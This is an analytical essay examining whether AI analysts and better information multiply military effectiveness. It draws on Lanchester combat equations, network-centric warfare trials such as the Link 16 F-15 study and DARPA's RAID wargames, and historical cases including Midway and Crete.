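All these calculations assume that each side's effectiveness stays constant throughout the battle. But a side's intelligence usually improves as it watches its enemy, while the enemy tries to prevent this. To model intelligence collection against such an enemy, Coulson's 2025 paper, announced in CCW's *New articles on Intelligence from Stephen Coulson*, uses Lanchester equations whose parameters change with time.

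A simple case shows how much timing can matter. Blue and Red each have 100 units, and each unit can destroy a tenth of an enemy unit per hour. Red knows where Blue is from the start, but Blue cannot fire until its analysts locate Red three hours later. By then Blue is down to 70 units. If both sides remain equally effective, Blue loses the battle and Red keeps 71 units. To draw, Blue's units would need to be about twice as effective as Red's.

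This supports Krishnan's emphasis on speed, up to a point. Cutting the initial delay from three hours to one minute would save Blue nearly 30 units. Cutting it from 90 seconds to 12, roughly the range of the fastest timings he cites, would save about a fifth of one unit. Seconds matter much more against a target that is about to move, such as a missile launcher, but in a steady exchange of fire most of the benefit comes from eliminating hours of delay.

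### Fire wasted on targets that are already dead

A burnt-out tank can look much like a working one from a distance, so gunners may keep shooting at it. Thomas Schreiber, of the US Army's research and development office, studied the value of avoiding this waste in *Note on the Combat Value of Intelligence and Command Control Systems* (1964). He used a pair of equations like Lanchester's to relate the efficiency of intelligence and command to firepower and numbers, and found that better control could be equivalent to a substantial increase in the size of a force.

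The size of the effect follows from one extra quantity. Let *e* be the share of destroyed Red units that Blue has recognised as destroyed. Blue spreads its fire over the *R* live units and also over (1 − *e*)(*R*₀ − *R*) wrecks that it takes for live ones. Red always knows which of its targets are alive. The equations become

d*B*/d*t* = −*ρR*

d*R*/d*t* = −*βB* × *R*/[*R* + (1 − *e*)(*R*₀ − *R*)]

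Dividing them and integrating down to zero on both sides gives the condition for a draw:

*βB*₀² = (2 − *e*)*ρR*₀²

With perfect control, *e* is 1 and the square law holds. With no control, *e* is 0 and Blue needs twice the strength. If the weapons are equal, *B*₀ = √2 × *R*₀, so 100 Red units that control their fire perfectly match 141 Blue units that cannot control theirs at all. *Targeting, Deployment, and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements* (Atkinson, Kress and MacKay, 2021) derives the same penalty for a force that gets no information about its kills.

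The advantage cannot exceed 1.41, because no analyst can do better than recognising every wreck. A force gets most of that advantage before its recognition is perfect. If it already recognises 90% of wrecks, recognising the rest would add the equivalent of only 5% more units.

*Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare* (Kress, 2020) describes a related model in which one side sees only part of the enemy force and scatters the rest of its fire. The table shows that side's handicap, calculated from Kress's formula.

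| Share of the enemy that Blue can see | Extra effectiveness Blue needs to draw | Or extra units |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 41% |
| 10% | 65% | 29% |
| 50% | 23% | 11% |
| 80% | 7% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Seeing the first tenth of the enemy removes about a third of the handicap, while seeing the last fifth removes very little. Kress concludes that information is generally less valuable than killing power, since a small proportional increase in killing power does more than the same increase in information. Atkinson and colleagues similarly prefer more units or better weapons to better targeting, unless the targeting is poor.

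Kress adds that an army choosing between "bits" and "shots" also has to consider what each costs. Supporters of the claim can fairly cite this point, because AI makes the bits much cheaper. An army on a fixed budget should then buy information until it can see nearly everything, which would leave more money for weapons. But it would still spend that remaining money on weapons, and doubling its AI analysts a second time would add almost nothing.

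### When one side can aim and the other cannot

The limit of 1.41 depends on Blue knowing where every Red unit is when the battle begins. If Red is hidden from the start, the limit disappears.

The defence analyst Seymour Deitchman modelled this case in 1962 with guerrilla ambushes in mind. Red's fighters are hidden and can aim at Blue's troops, who stand in the open. Blue can only shoot into the area where it thinks Red is. Red's losses therefore follow the area-fire equation and Blue's follow the aimed-fire one:

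d*B*/d*t* = −*ρR*

d*R*/d*t* = −*gBR*

Dividing gives *gB* d*B* = *ρ* d*R*. Integrating gives *g*(*B*₀² − *B*²)/2 = *ρ*(*R*₀ − *R*), so the battle is a draw when

*gB*₀² = 2*ρR*₀

Suppose 100 Red units are hidden, each can destroy a tenth of a Blue unit per hour (*ρ* = 0.1), and each Blue unit firing blind destroys one ten-thousandth of the Red force per hour (*g* = 0.0001). Then *B*₀² = 2 × 0.1 × 100/0.0001 = 200,000, and Blue needs about 447 units to fight to a draw. If Blue had the same weapons as Red and could aim them, it would need only 100. Knowing where the enemy is would have the same effect as multiplying Blue's numbers by about four and a half, or making its weapons twenty times as effective.

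The 447 comes from two factors. At the start, a Blue unit firing blind destroys 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 Red units an hour, a tenth of what it could destroy with aimed fire, as if each hidden unit could be in any of ten places and Blue had to shoot at all of them. Blue also loses a factor of two by shooting at places whose occupants are already dead. The product is 20, and √20 is 4.47, so Blue needs 4.47 times Red's 100 units. In general, a blind force with equal weapons needs √(2 × places per hidden unit) times the enemy's numbers. With two places per unit it needs twice the numbers, and with 50 it needs ten times.

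The combat equations support the claim about AI analysts most strongly here. The gain from narrowing down the places where an enemy could be has no fixed ceiling, and imagery and signals analysts do that work. Analysts who cut the possible places from ten per unit to two would reduce the force Blue needs from 447 to 200 without any improvement in weapons.

The gain depends on Red being few and scattered. On the same ground and with the same weapons, 400 hidden units can match 894 blind ones, but 2,000 hidden units can match only 2,000, because shells fired at random into a crowd usually hit somebody. The gain also depends on Blue being exposed while Red is not. If both sides' analysts find everything, the battle is an ordinary aimed-fire fight between equals, and if both find nothing, the linear law applies. A side with many AI analysts gets this advantage only while its enemy has no good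 way of finding its units.

The side with more computing may not be the one that is harder to find. In Deitchman's model, the guerrillas have better information without needing computers, because they live among civilians and choose where to ambush. A conventional army could use computing to take that advantage away, but its bases, radios and supply convoys would still be fairly easy to find.

Insurgencies add a second reason to value information, because more firepower can't replace it. Kress describes a model in which troops without good intelligence hit civilians, which angers people and brings the insurgents new recruits. Suppose 1,000 insurgents live in a population of 100,000. Troops who fire at random hit 99 civilians for every insurgent, and ten times the firepower multiplies both by ten. If half of the troops' fire is well informed, civilians make up just under half of the people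 hit. The troops will probably still create recruits, but far fewer for each insurgent they kill.

### Knowing where the enemy is weak

Generals also use information to choose their battles, and the square law makes this choice very valuable. In MacKay's Kursk-like example, a force of 100 loses to a force of 200 even though each of its units is three times as effective. If it can catch the 200 in two separate groups of 100, it beats both with the same weapons, with 82 units left after the first battle and 58 after the second.

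Even with equal weapons, a force of 100 can draw against 200 if it meets them in four separate groups of 50, because 4 × 50² = 100². By the calculations above, a draw against all 200 at once would take a fourfold gain in effectiveness. Analysts who can tell a commander that the enemy's divisions will be too far apart to help each other for the next two days may therefore be worth more than analysts who help each gun shoot better. The example assumes that the enemy's groups stay separate until each is attacked.

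Slavík and Švigler (2026), in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields*, show that a force facing several enemy groups at once destroys the most units by sending either nothing or exactly enough to wipe out the enemy at every place, with at most one exception. For example, a force of 100 might face groups of 60, 50 and 40 with equal weapons. Sending 60 against the first group and 40 against the third destroys 100 enemy units, while dividing the force evenly destroys about 41. All 100 attackers are lost in both cases.

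Part of that difference comes from concentrating forces, which doesn't require knowing the size of each enemy group. A commander who knew only where the groups were, and sent his whole force against one at random, would destroy between 40 and 60 units and keep most of his own. But he would need to know the size of each group to choose the best plan for destroying the enemy.

Finding that plan takes little computing at realistic sizes. Slavík and Švigler prove that the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. But they also give an exact method for forces counted in whole units, and with ten enemy groups there are only 1,024 combinations of groups to wipe out, all of which a laptop could check. Learning the numbers 60, 50 and 40, which Slavík and Švigler take as known, is harder.

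### Many cheap weapons against a few good ones

Drones have revived interest in the square law. The Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* says two mathematical theories govern mass on the battlefield: the square law and the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, a US naval officer who modelled missile exchanges between warships. RAND's January 2026 report on AI and future warfare also uses the square law to compare quantity with quality.

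ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* reports a RAND example in which 300 very capable autonomous jets, with a 9-to-1 advantage in killing power, fight 950 cheaper drones. Multiplying relative killing power by the square of the numbers gives the jets a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. RAND compares this to Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, which had roughly the same advantage over the American P-51 in 1945. Three times as many P-51s would have been enough to cancel it. The RAND researchers think nine to one is probably about the largest advantage in quality a side can get over a sophisticated opponent. If better analysis is one more kind of quality, it would be worth at most about a three-to-one advantage in numbers.

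The result depends a lot on what "9-to-1" measures. In the calculation it is a kill rate, and over the whole battle the jets shoot down about 650 drones while the drones destroy all 300 jets, a loss exchange ratio of 2.2 to 1. If the jets could keep up a loss exchange ratio of 9 to 1, they would destroy all 950 drones and lose about 106 jets.

Cost strengthens the case for quantity. ScienceBlog reports RAND's estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the American XQ-58 Valkyrie. Equal spending would buy 4.7 times as many robotic fighters, and each J-20 would have to be 22 times as effective as each of them to compensate. Robotic aircraft also need no pilots to train, and an air force could store them for years like missiles.

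Supporters of the claim could answer with Deitchman's model. The RAND comparison assumes that all 950 drones can find the jets and shoot at them. If instead the two sides had equally good weapons, but the drones had to search ten places for every jet while the jets could see every drone, 300 jets would match about 1,340 drones. An air force with much better sensors and analysis could reverse RAND's result, provided the drones couldn't share what they saw with one another.

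AI also contributes to both sides of this comparison. The cheap drones need onboard computing to fly and fight by themselves, and many small chips may be more useful for that than one large data centre. RAND, as quoted by the MIT Security Studies Program, advises the US military to look for uses of AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience", a list that does not include superior analysis.

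### How well the equations fit real battles

J. H. Engel's 1954 study of Iwo Jima, where American forces fought a Japanese garrison for the island in 1945, was titled *A verification of Lanchester's law*. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations*, by Das, reviews later attempts to fit other battles, which were less successful. Ronald Fricker found that neither the square law nor the linear law adequately described the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45. Dean Hartley and Robert Helmbold got poor results from the square law for the Inchon–Seoul campaign in Korea unless they divided it into smaller engagements. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes found that none of the classical laws consistently fitted Kursk and the Ardennes. Turkes also showed that many different versions could be made to fit the Kursk data, which is almost as damaging to the theory as finding no fit.

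Das's own study of Kursk models tanks and artillery separately and fits better when it divides the battle into stages, which makes sense because conditions changed as the fighting moved. But the numbers then have to be worked out again for each stage after the event. Kursk also shows that a side can have the better loss exchange ratio and still fail. By Das's figures, the Germans lost 98 tanks at Prokhorovka, the battle's decisive phase, against 414 Soviet tanks, and Hitler then called off the offensive.

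MacKay argues that we should expect the square law to fit battle records poorly. The law describes constant, blind slaughter, and armies in that situation don't keep careful daily records. Where good records exist, they more likely describe a series of small engagements.

The poor fits have mixed implications for the value of information. Jerome Bracken proposed a general version of the equations in which a side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers raised to a power *p* and its own numbers raised to a power *q*. The draw condition becomes *βB*₀^*α* = *ρR*₀^*α*, where *α* = 1 + *p* − *q*. The value of *α* is 2 in the square law and 1 in the linear law. According to MacKay, Hartley analysed a range of battles and got *p* = 0.45 and *q* = 0.75, which makes *α* equal to 0.7.

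A lower *α* makes effectiveness more valuable compared with numbers. The table shows how large a numerical advantage the same hypothetical 16-fold lead in compute would offset, assuming it yields a fourfold gain in effectiveness.

| Law | *α* | Enemy numerical advantage offset |
|---|---|---|
| Square law | 2 | 2 to 1 |
| Linear law | 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Hartley's fit | 0.7 | 7.2 to 1 |

Coulson's square root therefore comes from the square law, which real battles have not followed reliably. Hartley's figure would make information much more valuable than Coulson suggests, but it is an average over very different battles. The best-fitting powers vary so widely between battles that MacKay considers this type of model of little use for predicting any particular one. Such models therefore can't establish whether AI analysts will offset a sevenfold disadvantage or only a twofold one.

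The uncertainty could also affect AI planning. Kress notes that large combat simulations use Lanchester equations and their variants, and Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, calls the way a model computes losses one of its most critical parts. If an AI planner tested thousands of plans in a simulation built on the square law, it would tend to pick plans that mass as many units as possible in one place, which could be the worst choice against an enemy with accurate long-range missiles.

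## What trials of networked forces found

The combat equations need a figure for how much a force gains from better information, and American defence researchers spent about a decade trying to measure it. They were testing *network-centric warfare*, the doctrine that linking sensors, commanders and shooters multiplies combat power. This doctrine is the closest precedent for Krishnan's claim, but it relies on data links instead of AI analysts.

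### The theory and its arithmetic

The idea took hold in the US military in the years after the 1991 Gulf War. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka described it in a 1998 article, and David Alberts and Garstka later reduced it to four steps, which RAND set out to test in *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005):

1. A well-networked force shares information better.
2. Sharing improves the information and gives everyone a similar picture of the battle, known as shared situational awareness.
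3. Units that share a picture can coordinate without waiting for orders, and commanders can decide faster.
4. The force becomes dramatically more effective.

The claim about networked forces, like the one about computing power, depends on a chain of steps. Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015) point out in *Kinetic and Cyber* that a bottleneck at any step can limit the result.

Some enthusiasts expected the gains to be exponential. In *The Impact of Network Performance on Warfighter Effectiveness* (2006), RAND quotes a formula from writers on Army doctrine:

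combat power = [(manoeuvre + firepower + protection) × leadership]^information

The formula can't be right as it stands, because its result depends on the units. If the part in brackets is 10, doubling information from 1 to 2 raises combat power from 10 to 100. If larger units make the part in brackets 0.5 for the same army, the same doubling halves its combat power.

Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb from the computer industry, partly inspired the theory. It holds that a network's value grows with the number of possible links between its members. Ten radios have 45 possible links and a hundred have 4,950. But battlefield radios have to share the airwaves. In one set of wireless experiments cited by RAND, the capacity left for each of *n* radios fell in proportion to 1/*n*^1.68. At that rate, going from ten radios to a hundred would leave each radio with about a forty-eighth of its capacity,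 and the whole network would carry only about a fifth as much. Supporters of the theory reply that soldiers need to be able to reach anyone, but don't need to talk to everyone at once.

### F-15s with and without a data link

The best evidence for the theory comes from air combat. In the mid-1990s, at the request of Congress, the US Air Force compared F-15 fighters with only voice radio to F-15s that also had Link 16, a data link that shows each pilot the aircraft that others on the network have detected. Pilots flew more than 12,000 sorties during regular training. The fights ranged from two against two to eight against sixteen, by day and by night.

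Both groups flew the same type of aircraft, and both had help from controllers aboard an AWACS, a large radar aircraft. The opposing fighters had only voice radio, and their capability stayed the same throughout the project. RAND gives the average number of enemy aircraft "destroyed" for each F-15 lost:

| | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 | 2.6 times |
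| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 | 2.6 times |

At the daytime rates, destroying 100 enemy aircraft would have cost about 32 F-15s without the data link and about 12 with it.

The Air Force's figures didn't explain the improvement, so RAND looked at how much each kind of network could carry. A controller speaking on the radio can describe about three aircraft every ten seconds. After ten seconds, a fast jet has moved so far that the report is little use. A four-against-four fight with an AWACS involves nine aircraft, so one voice channel can keep at most a third of them up to date. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, and each slot can carry the position of one aircraft.

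The pilots also had less to work out in their heads. With voice radio, they had to turn each spoken report into a position and a speed and guess where the aircraft would be next, all while listening for more reports. Link 16 showed them where the aircraft were. They told RAND that they used the time saved to fight differently. A wingman normally guarded the leader against attacks from unknown directions, but could now attack as well. Pilots could also approach the enemy from a good position before their own radar had found him, or chase him towards other F-15s that were waiting with their radars off.

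The evidence for this account of the causes is thin. RAND had no records of what the pilots knew or decided during the fights. It formally interviewed two pilots who had used Link 16 and discussed its findings with four others. It describes its analysis as "not fully conclusive". The Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, which existed to promote this kind of change, helped pay for the study, and the study's project monitor was Garstka, who had co-written the theory. None of that casts doubt on the kill ratios, which the Air Force had measured years earlier.

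The result gives the compute claim limited support. Link 16 turned a stream of reports into a picture pilots could act on, as AI analysts are supposed to do for commanders. The gain of 2.6 times was large, and it came from information alone, with the same aircraft and missiles. But much of it came from delivering information that the AWACS already had. Once every pilot can see every aircraft the network has detected, ten times the capacity would show them nothing new. The enemy also never got a data link, so the project measured a one-sided advantage.

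### Why more networking sometimes made things worse

RAND's 2006 study looked for the point where the gains stop. It simulated each soldier as a small program that moves around a map and reacts to what it sees and hears. In the simplest version, six Blue infantrymen cross a town held by 100 Red fighters. A seventh Blue soldier has a long-range weapon that can hit any part of the town, but he fires only when the infantry send him a target. RAND varied how many messages the radio link could carry, how late they arrived, how often they got through and how accurate they were.

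RAND then fitted a formula to the results. The table shows the loss ratio it gives (Red casualties divided by Blue casualties) with the other three factors at their middle values.

| Messages the link can carry per time step | Loss ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 15 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 7.7 |

The first five messages help a great deal, but the next fifteen add almost nothing, presumably because six men can find only so many targets at a time. RAND concluded that too little capacity on a link could cut effectiveness in half, and that delays could cut it by up to 50% even when capacity was sufficient.

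A more realistic version allowed for congestion. RAND's formula implies that about 88% of messages get through when traffic fills 10% of the link's capacity, but only about 35% when it fills 30%. A force that sends everyone everything can therefore lose the messages it needs most. Better sensors helped a lot when the link was good but very little when it was poor.

In another scenario, better sensing did harm. Four Blue squads, with drones overhead, tried to stop Red leaders and their guards from reaching a mosque. Both sides had only line-of-sight weapons, and their infantry were about equally good. When RAND let the Blue infantry see further, the loss ratio got worse. Blue was looking for a fight, so seeing further led to more fights, which were even and killed people on both sides. Information about the enemy helps if a force uses it to shoot from somewhere safe or to avoid the enemy,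 and Blue did neither.

RAND then gave Blue a weapon that could hit targets beyond its line of sight. Better drone sensing and communications now helped, because Blue could strike the targets it found without coming into contact with them. In later runs, RAND also recorded whether Blue kept all the Red leaders out of the mosque.

| Soldiers per Blue squad | Loss ratio, direct fire only | Missions that succeeded | Loss ratio, with indirect fire | Missions that succeeded |
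|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.64 | 10% | 1.92 | 34% |
| 9 | 1.67 | 17% | 1.19 | 39% |
| 12 | 1.76 | 28% | 1.19 | 38% |

The loss ratio was a poor guide to success here. With direct fire only, doubling the size of the squads barely changed the ratio but nearly tripled the chance of success. With 12-man squads, adding the new weapon worsened the ratio but improved the chance of success. A commander who judged a network by its loss ratio, as the Link 16 project did, could have rejected the option more likely to stop the Red leaders.

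The simulations used simplified soldiers in invented towns, and RAND warns that such simulations need more validation. But an experiment with real people in the simulated battle had a similar result. Downes, Kwinn and Brown, whose 2004 work RAND cites, could not conclude that the Army's Land Warrior equipment, which improved infantry's awareness, made them more lethal or more likely to survive. They thought such troops would benefit only if they could also call on something like artillery or attack helicopters. The same condition would apply to troops guided by AI analysts.

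### Command experiments with real officers

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran two programmes in the 2000s that measured what commanders knew as well as how they fought. Between 2004 and 2007 it tested a future force that would rely less on heavy armour and more on drones, ground sensors and precise long-range weapons. US soldiers in mock-up vehicles fought simulated battles against military professionals. Kott and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory report that better awareness led to significantly better results. A key predictor of the outcome was the difference in information available to each side, so the US side gained by hiding from its opponent as well as by finding it.

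This supports the claim that better information leads to better fighting, and the evidence comes from human commanders rather than simulated soldiers. But the commanders in the same experiments assessed the available information correctly only about 60% of the time. They held on to early beliefs, dismissed correct reports, and thought their picture was more complete than it was. Some overestimated the enemy and slowed down to collect more information, while others underestimated the enemy and ran into them unprepared.

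More than half of all decisions were about collecting information, and the officers considered seeing the hardest task and shooting the easiest. Talking to each other didn't reliably help. In one experiment, three of seven episodes of collaboration improved the commander's understanding, two distracted him from something more important, and two reinforced a mistake.

Supporters of the compute claim could reasonably take this as an argument for AI analysts. If people misread 40% of the information in front of them, software that reads it correctly should be very useful. DARPA's other programme, RAID, tested almost exactly that, using software to estimate where a hidden enemy was and what he would do next.

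In *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, Kott and Milks (2016) describe wargames in a city district of two kilometres by two. Blue typically had 18 four-man teams and five armoured vehicles, and Red had 20 three-man teams who knew the area better. At the start Blue knew of only a fifth to a quarter of the Red force. In half of the games a Blue commander worked with a staff of four. In the other half he had software instead of a staff, and it received the same information. The retired officers who played Red were free to improvise, and they couldn't tell whether the Blue commander had a staff or the software.

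The researchers scored each estimate by drawing a circle around every place where Blue thought an enemy was, then widening the circles until they covered half of the enemy's real positions. By this measure, 33.9% of the software's estimates were accurate to within 50 metres, compared with 9.6% of the staff's. Sixty per cent of the software's estimates were accurate to within 76 metres, and 60% of the staff's to within 115 metres. The software took between 30 seconds and five minutes to produce an update. Kott and colleagues also report that commanders with more accurate estimates tended to score better in the wargames.

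Kott and Milks acknowledge that the measure considers only the better half of each estimate, and that a different cut-off could have changed the result considerably. It also seems to impose no penalty for false guesses, so an analyst who marked every building in the district would do very well. High scores may also be partly a cause of accuracy, because a commander who is winning holds more ground and can see more of the enemy from it.

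Even so, RAID is about the most direct early test of an AI analyst against human ones. Years before today's language models, the software did better than the human analysts at a narrow task with the same evidence. Each commander had only one system, so the test didn't measure what more systems would have added.

### The Stryker brigade exercise

In May 2003 the Army put its first Stryker brigade, a force of wheeled armoured vehicles connected by a digital network, through an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. In another case study for the Office of Force Transformation, RAND compared the brigade with light infantry brigades that had attacked the same kind of mock town without such a network. The light infantry had typically suffered about ten casualties for each one they inflicted, while the Stryker brigade suffered about one.

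The tenfold improvement is much larger than the one Link 16 produced, but it is also much harder to attribute to the network. The Stryker brigade had armoured vehicles to carry its infantry and a larger reconnaissance force, as well as a better network. Soldiers who ride to the edge of a town behind armour will probably fare better than those who walk, whatever information their commander has. The exercise tested a whole new type of brigade, so nobody can tell from the totals how much of the gain came from the network.

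### What the network showed in Iraq

Two months before that exercise, American troops had gone to war with a less complete network. *Network Centric Warfare Case Study*, by Cammons, Tisserand and colleagues, examines how the Army's V Corps and its 3rd Infantry Division used that network during the advance from Kuwait to Baghdad in March and April 2003. It draws on interviews with more than 50 people and a survey sent to 1,875 officers, of whom 539 replied.

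The most popular new system was Blue Force Tracker, which showed friendly vehicles as blue icons on a digital map and sent text messages by satellite. There were only about 1,200 sets in the whole theatre, normally two per combat company. Officers said that knowing where their neighbours were let them move faster, take more risks, and join up with other units at night and in sandstorms. Several believed the system had prevented friendly-fire deaths, although the study collected no direct data on that. Units still relied mainly on voice radio to understand what was going on, because an icon shows where a unit is but not whether it is in trouble.

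The picture of the enemy was much worse, and senior officers said it was poorer than their training had led them to expect. Iraqi forces abandoned their expected formations within a day, and much of the resistance came from towns, where the Americans found it almost impossible to collect intelligence. The Army's main system for distributing intelligence depended on a communications network that reached brigades only when they had stopped for more than two hours, and battalions only when they had stopped for more than eight. During the offensive it mostly didn't work at those levels. One officer complained of "attacking blind", and units often found the enemy by running into them.

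The difference arises because a friendly vehicle reports its own position, which the network only has to pass on, while somebody has to find an enemy fighter. Networks are good at distributing what one part of a force already knows, and AI analysts are meant to help find the enemy. A supporter of the compute claim could therefore cite Iraq in 2003 as an example of too little analysis. That is partly fair, but better analysis couldn't have made up for all of the missing reports from inside the towns, or for a network that cut out whenever the troops were moving.

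How much equipment a unit had was also only weakly related to how much it gained from it. The 3rd Infantry Division's supply troops expected 384 sets of a similar messaging system and received 19. They put them where they mattered most, invented short codes for fuel and ammunition reports, and ended up with the most reliable communications in their command. British forces got 47 Blue Force Trackers shortly before the invasion and, according to Cammons and colleagues, gained little from them because their commanders had no experience with such a system. The Office of Force Transformation's *A Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005), conducted with the British Ministry of Defence, found that Blue Force Tracker contributed significantly to combat effectiveness, but that the allies differed in how well they could use it and that units needed time to train.

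The Army division's commander had satellite radio and a live map, while the commander of the 1st US Marine Division directed his troops from one vehicle with a satellite phone and a map fixed to its side, from which an aide erased enemy symbols. The Marines reached Baghdad at about the same time as the Army. They took a different route against different units, so this isn't a controlled test, but the similar timing makes it hard to argue that the Army's better network decided the campaign.

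The Iraqi army was also an easy opponent. Cammons and colleagues call it largely inept and note that it never tried to disrupt the American networks. They warn that the results might be very different against a more capable enemy, and that their findings may not apply to cities or to keeping order after a victory.

### Winning engagements and winning wars

Baghdad fell within three weeks, but an insurgency followed, and American combat forces stayed until 2011 to help keep order. Blue Force Tracker still showed where the patrols were, but it couldn't show which residents had buried bombs on their routes or persuade neighbours to report them. In 2005, Cammons and colleagues cautioned that networked forces still need enough competent troops to control ground and the people who live on it.

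Colonel Harry Tunnell led a Stryker brigade that suffered heavy casualties in Kandahar province, Afghanistan, in 2009 and 2010. He believed in network-centric warfare and had tried to practise it. He argued that the promised benefits didn't appear because the Army had bought the equipment without adopting the doctrine, training and leadership needed to fight that way.

Defenders of the theory can accept nearly all of this. Cebrowski and Garstka argued from the start that organisation and doctrine must change along with technology, and Cammons and colleagues say that armed forces need comprehensive changes in training, organisation and leadership to benefit from networking. On this view, the war in Afghanistan tested an army that had only half adopted networked ways of working, against an enemy whose strength was political and rural, so it offers little evidence of what networks do in battles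 between conventional forces.

The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test in war. No army has perfect doctrine or training, so a defender of the theory can always blame them for a disappointing result. The reply also weakens the case for compute considerably. If a force benefits only after years of reorganisation, the number of sets it owns or AI analysts it can run doesn't predict how well it will fight.

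The Air Force's trial avoids this problem because it compared trained pilots with and without the link and counted simulated kills. But a count of simulated kills can't show that a better kill ratio ends a war. In Afghanistan the United States had better sensors, communications and aircraft than its enemy for twenty years, but the Taliban still took Kabul in August 2021.

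## How far intelligence decided past battles

Real wars are harder to learn from than trials because each battle happened only once. Nobody can rerun the summer of 1942 without the codebreakers, so judging how much intelligence mattered requires estimating what would have happened without it.

### Estimating a war that never took place

The most common method is the *counterfactual*, an argument about what would have happened if one thing had been different. A historian might ask what an admiral would have done without codebreakers, then trace the consequences. Many historians distrust this as guesswork, but Lebow (2011), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, argues that it differs from ordinary historical explanation only in degree, because both depend on their assumptions and the logic that links them. Still, each added assumption makes the conclusion less certain. If a conclusion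 needs five steps and each is 80% likely, all five hold only about a third of the time. MacKay (2022), in *Killing Captain Hindsight*, describes history as happening once but within "an envelope of possibilities", so a good counterfactual also has to account for how likely the real result was.

Historians can also compare two battles that were alike in most respects except for what one side knew. No two battles match closely, so other differences may explain the result. Occasionally a side loses its intelligence for reasons that have little to do with the fighting, such as a change in the enemy's cipher machine. This gives historians a partial natural experiment, but other conditions usually change before the codebreakers can read the enemy's messages again.

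Statisticians prefer to analyze hundreds of battles at once, using regression to estimate how strongly each factor is associated with victory when the others are held constant. But someone has to score each battle for surprise or leadership, usually knowing who won, which can bias them toward crediting the winning side with good leadership.

The best-known cases are also a biased sample. Suppose armies with excellent intelligence won 60 of 100 battles, and historians wrote books about 20 of the victories and 2 of the defeats. A reader of those books would conclude that excellent intelligence wins 91% of the time. Secrecy has made this bias worse for the Second World War. Britain hid its breaking of German ciphers until the 1970s, and the revelation led to many books on *Ultra*, the intelligence obtained from those ciphers. The German navy's codebreakers also read much of the Allies' convoy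 traffic, but Germany lost and far fewer books describe their work.

### Midway, where codebreaking brought on the battle

In the spring of 1942, US Navy codebreakers at Pearl Harbor could read fragments of the main Japanese naval code, which pointed to an attack on a place the Japanese called AF. The codebreakers suspected that AF was Midway, an American-held atoll in the central Pacific. To check, they had the garrison radio an unencrypted message that its water plant had broken down. A Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of water. By late May, Admiral Chester Nimitz knew roughly when the attack would come, from which direction, and which carriers would lead it.

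Nimitz used the warning to gather his ships, recalling the carriers *Enterprise* and *Hornet* from the South Pacific. Dockyard workers patched up the damaged *Yorktown* in about three days. Japan had sent eight carriers to sea but scattered them, including two on a side operation against the Aleutian Islands. Only four led the attack on Midway, and Nimitz had three waiting to the north-east of it. Counting the aircraft based on the atoll, he had more planes than the four Japanese carriers. The square law predicts this kind of gain from catching part of an enemy's force.

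The Americans knew the Japanese plan for Midway, but 4 June 1942 still did not go smoothly for them. Their carriers' torpedo squadrons attacked first, lost 35 of 41 aircraft and hit nothing. Most of *Hornet*'s planes never found the enemy. The dive-bombers from *Enterprise* found no ships at the expected position and were running short of fuel when their leader, Wade McClusky, spotted a lone Japanese destroyer and followed its course. His aircraft and *Yorktown*'s then wrecked three carriers in about five minutes. Planes from the fourth Japanese carrier crippled *Yorktown* before American dive-bombers hit that carrier in the afternoon.

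If McClusky had turned back, *Yorktown*'s bombers would probably have wrecked only one carrier, leaving three Japanese carriers against three American ones. Without codebreaking, Nimitz would have missed the battle, since his carriers would have been in harbour or in the wrong part of the ocean. Codebreaking gave him a good chance of winning but did not guarantee it.

Intelligence had even less effect on the outcome of the whole war. By the end of 1943 the US Navy had commissioned seven new large carriers and nine light ones, and Japan could not have built as many. If the United States had lost at Midway, more Americans would have died and the war would perhaps have lasted a year or more longer, but it is hard to see how the United States could have lost the Pacific war.

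### Crete, where the defenders knew the plan and lost

In May 1941 Germany prepared to capture Crete from the air, and British codebreakers read the German air force's messages about it. From these, Bernard Freyberg, the New Zealand general in charge of the defence, learned the main targets, the approximate strength of the force and the date. He had about 42,000 troops, roughly a quarter of them Greek, against about 22,000 Germans. German intelligence had expected a garrison of only about 5,000.

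On 20 May the paratroopers landed among defenders who were ready for them and suffered heavy losses. But at Maleme airfield, the commander of the New Zealand battalion on the hill above the runway lost contact with his forward companies, believed the Germans had overrun them, and withdrew that night. The next day German transport planes began landing reinforcements on the airfield under fire, and by 1 June Germany held the island.

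| | Midway: defender | Midway: attacker | Crete: defender | Crete: attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main forces | 3 carriers, about 360 aircraft including those on the atoll | 4 carriers, about 250 aircraft | About 42,000 troops, almost no aircraft | About 22,000 troops, more than 1,000 aircraft including transports |
| Losses | 1 carrier, about 150 aircraft, about 300 dead | 4 carriers, about 250 aircraft, about 3,000 dead | About 1,700 soldiers and 1,800 sailors dead, about 12,000 captured, not counting Greek losses | About 4,000 dead or missing, about 300 aircraft |

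Midway and Crete are useful to compare because the defenders of both islands knew what was coming. Nimitz had the aircraft and ships to act on the warning. On Crete, the RAF had withdrawn its last fighters the day before the assault, so German aircraft made it dangerous for Freyberg's battalions to move in daylight. The battalions were also short of radios and transport. But the comparison is far from a controlled experiment, because Midway was a naval battle, Crete was a land battle, and a single battalion's withdrawal may have lost Crete.

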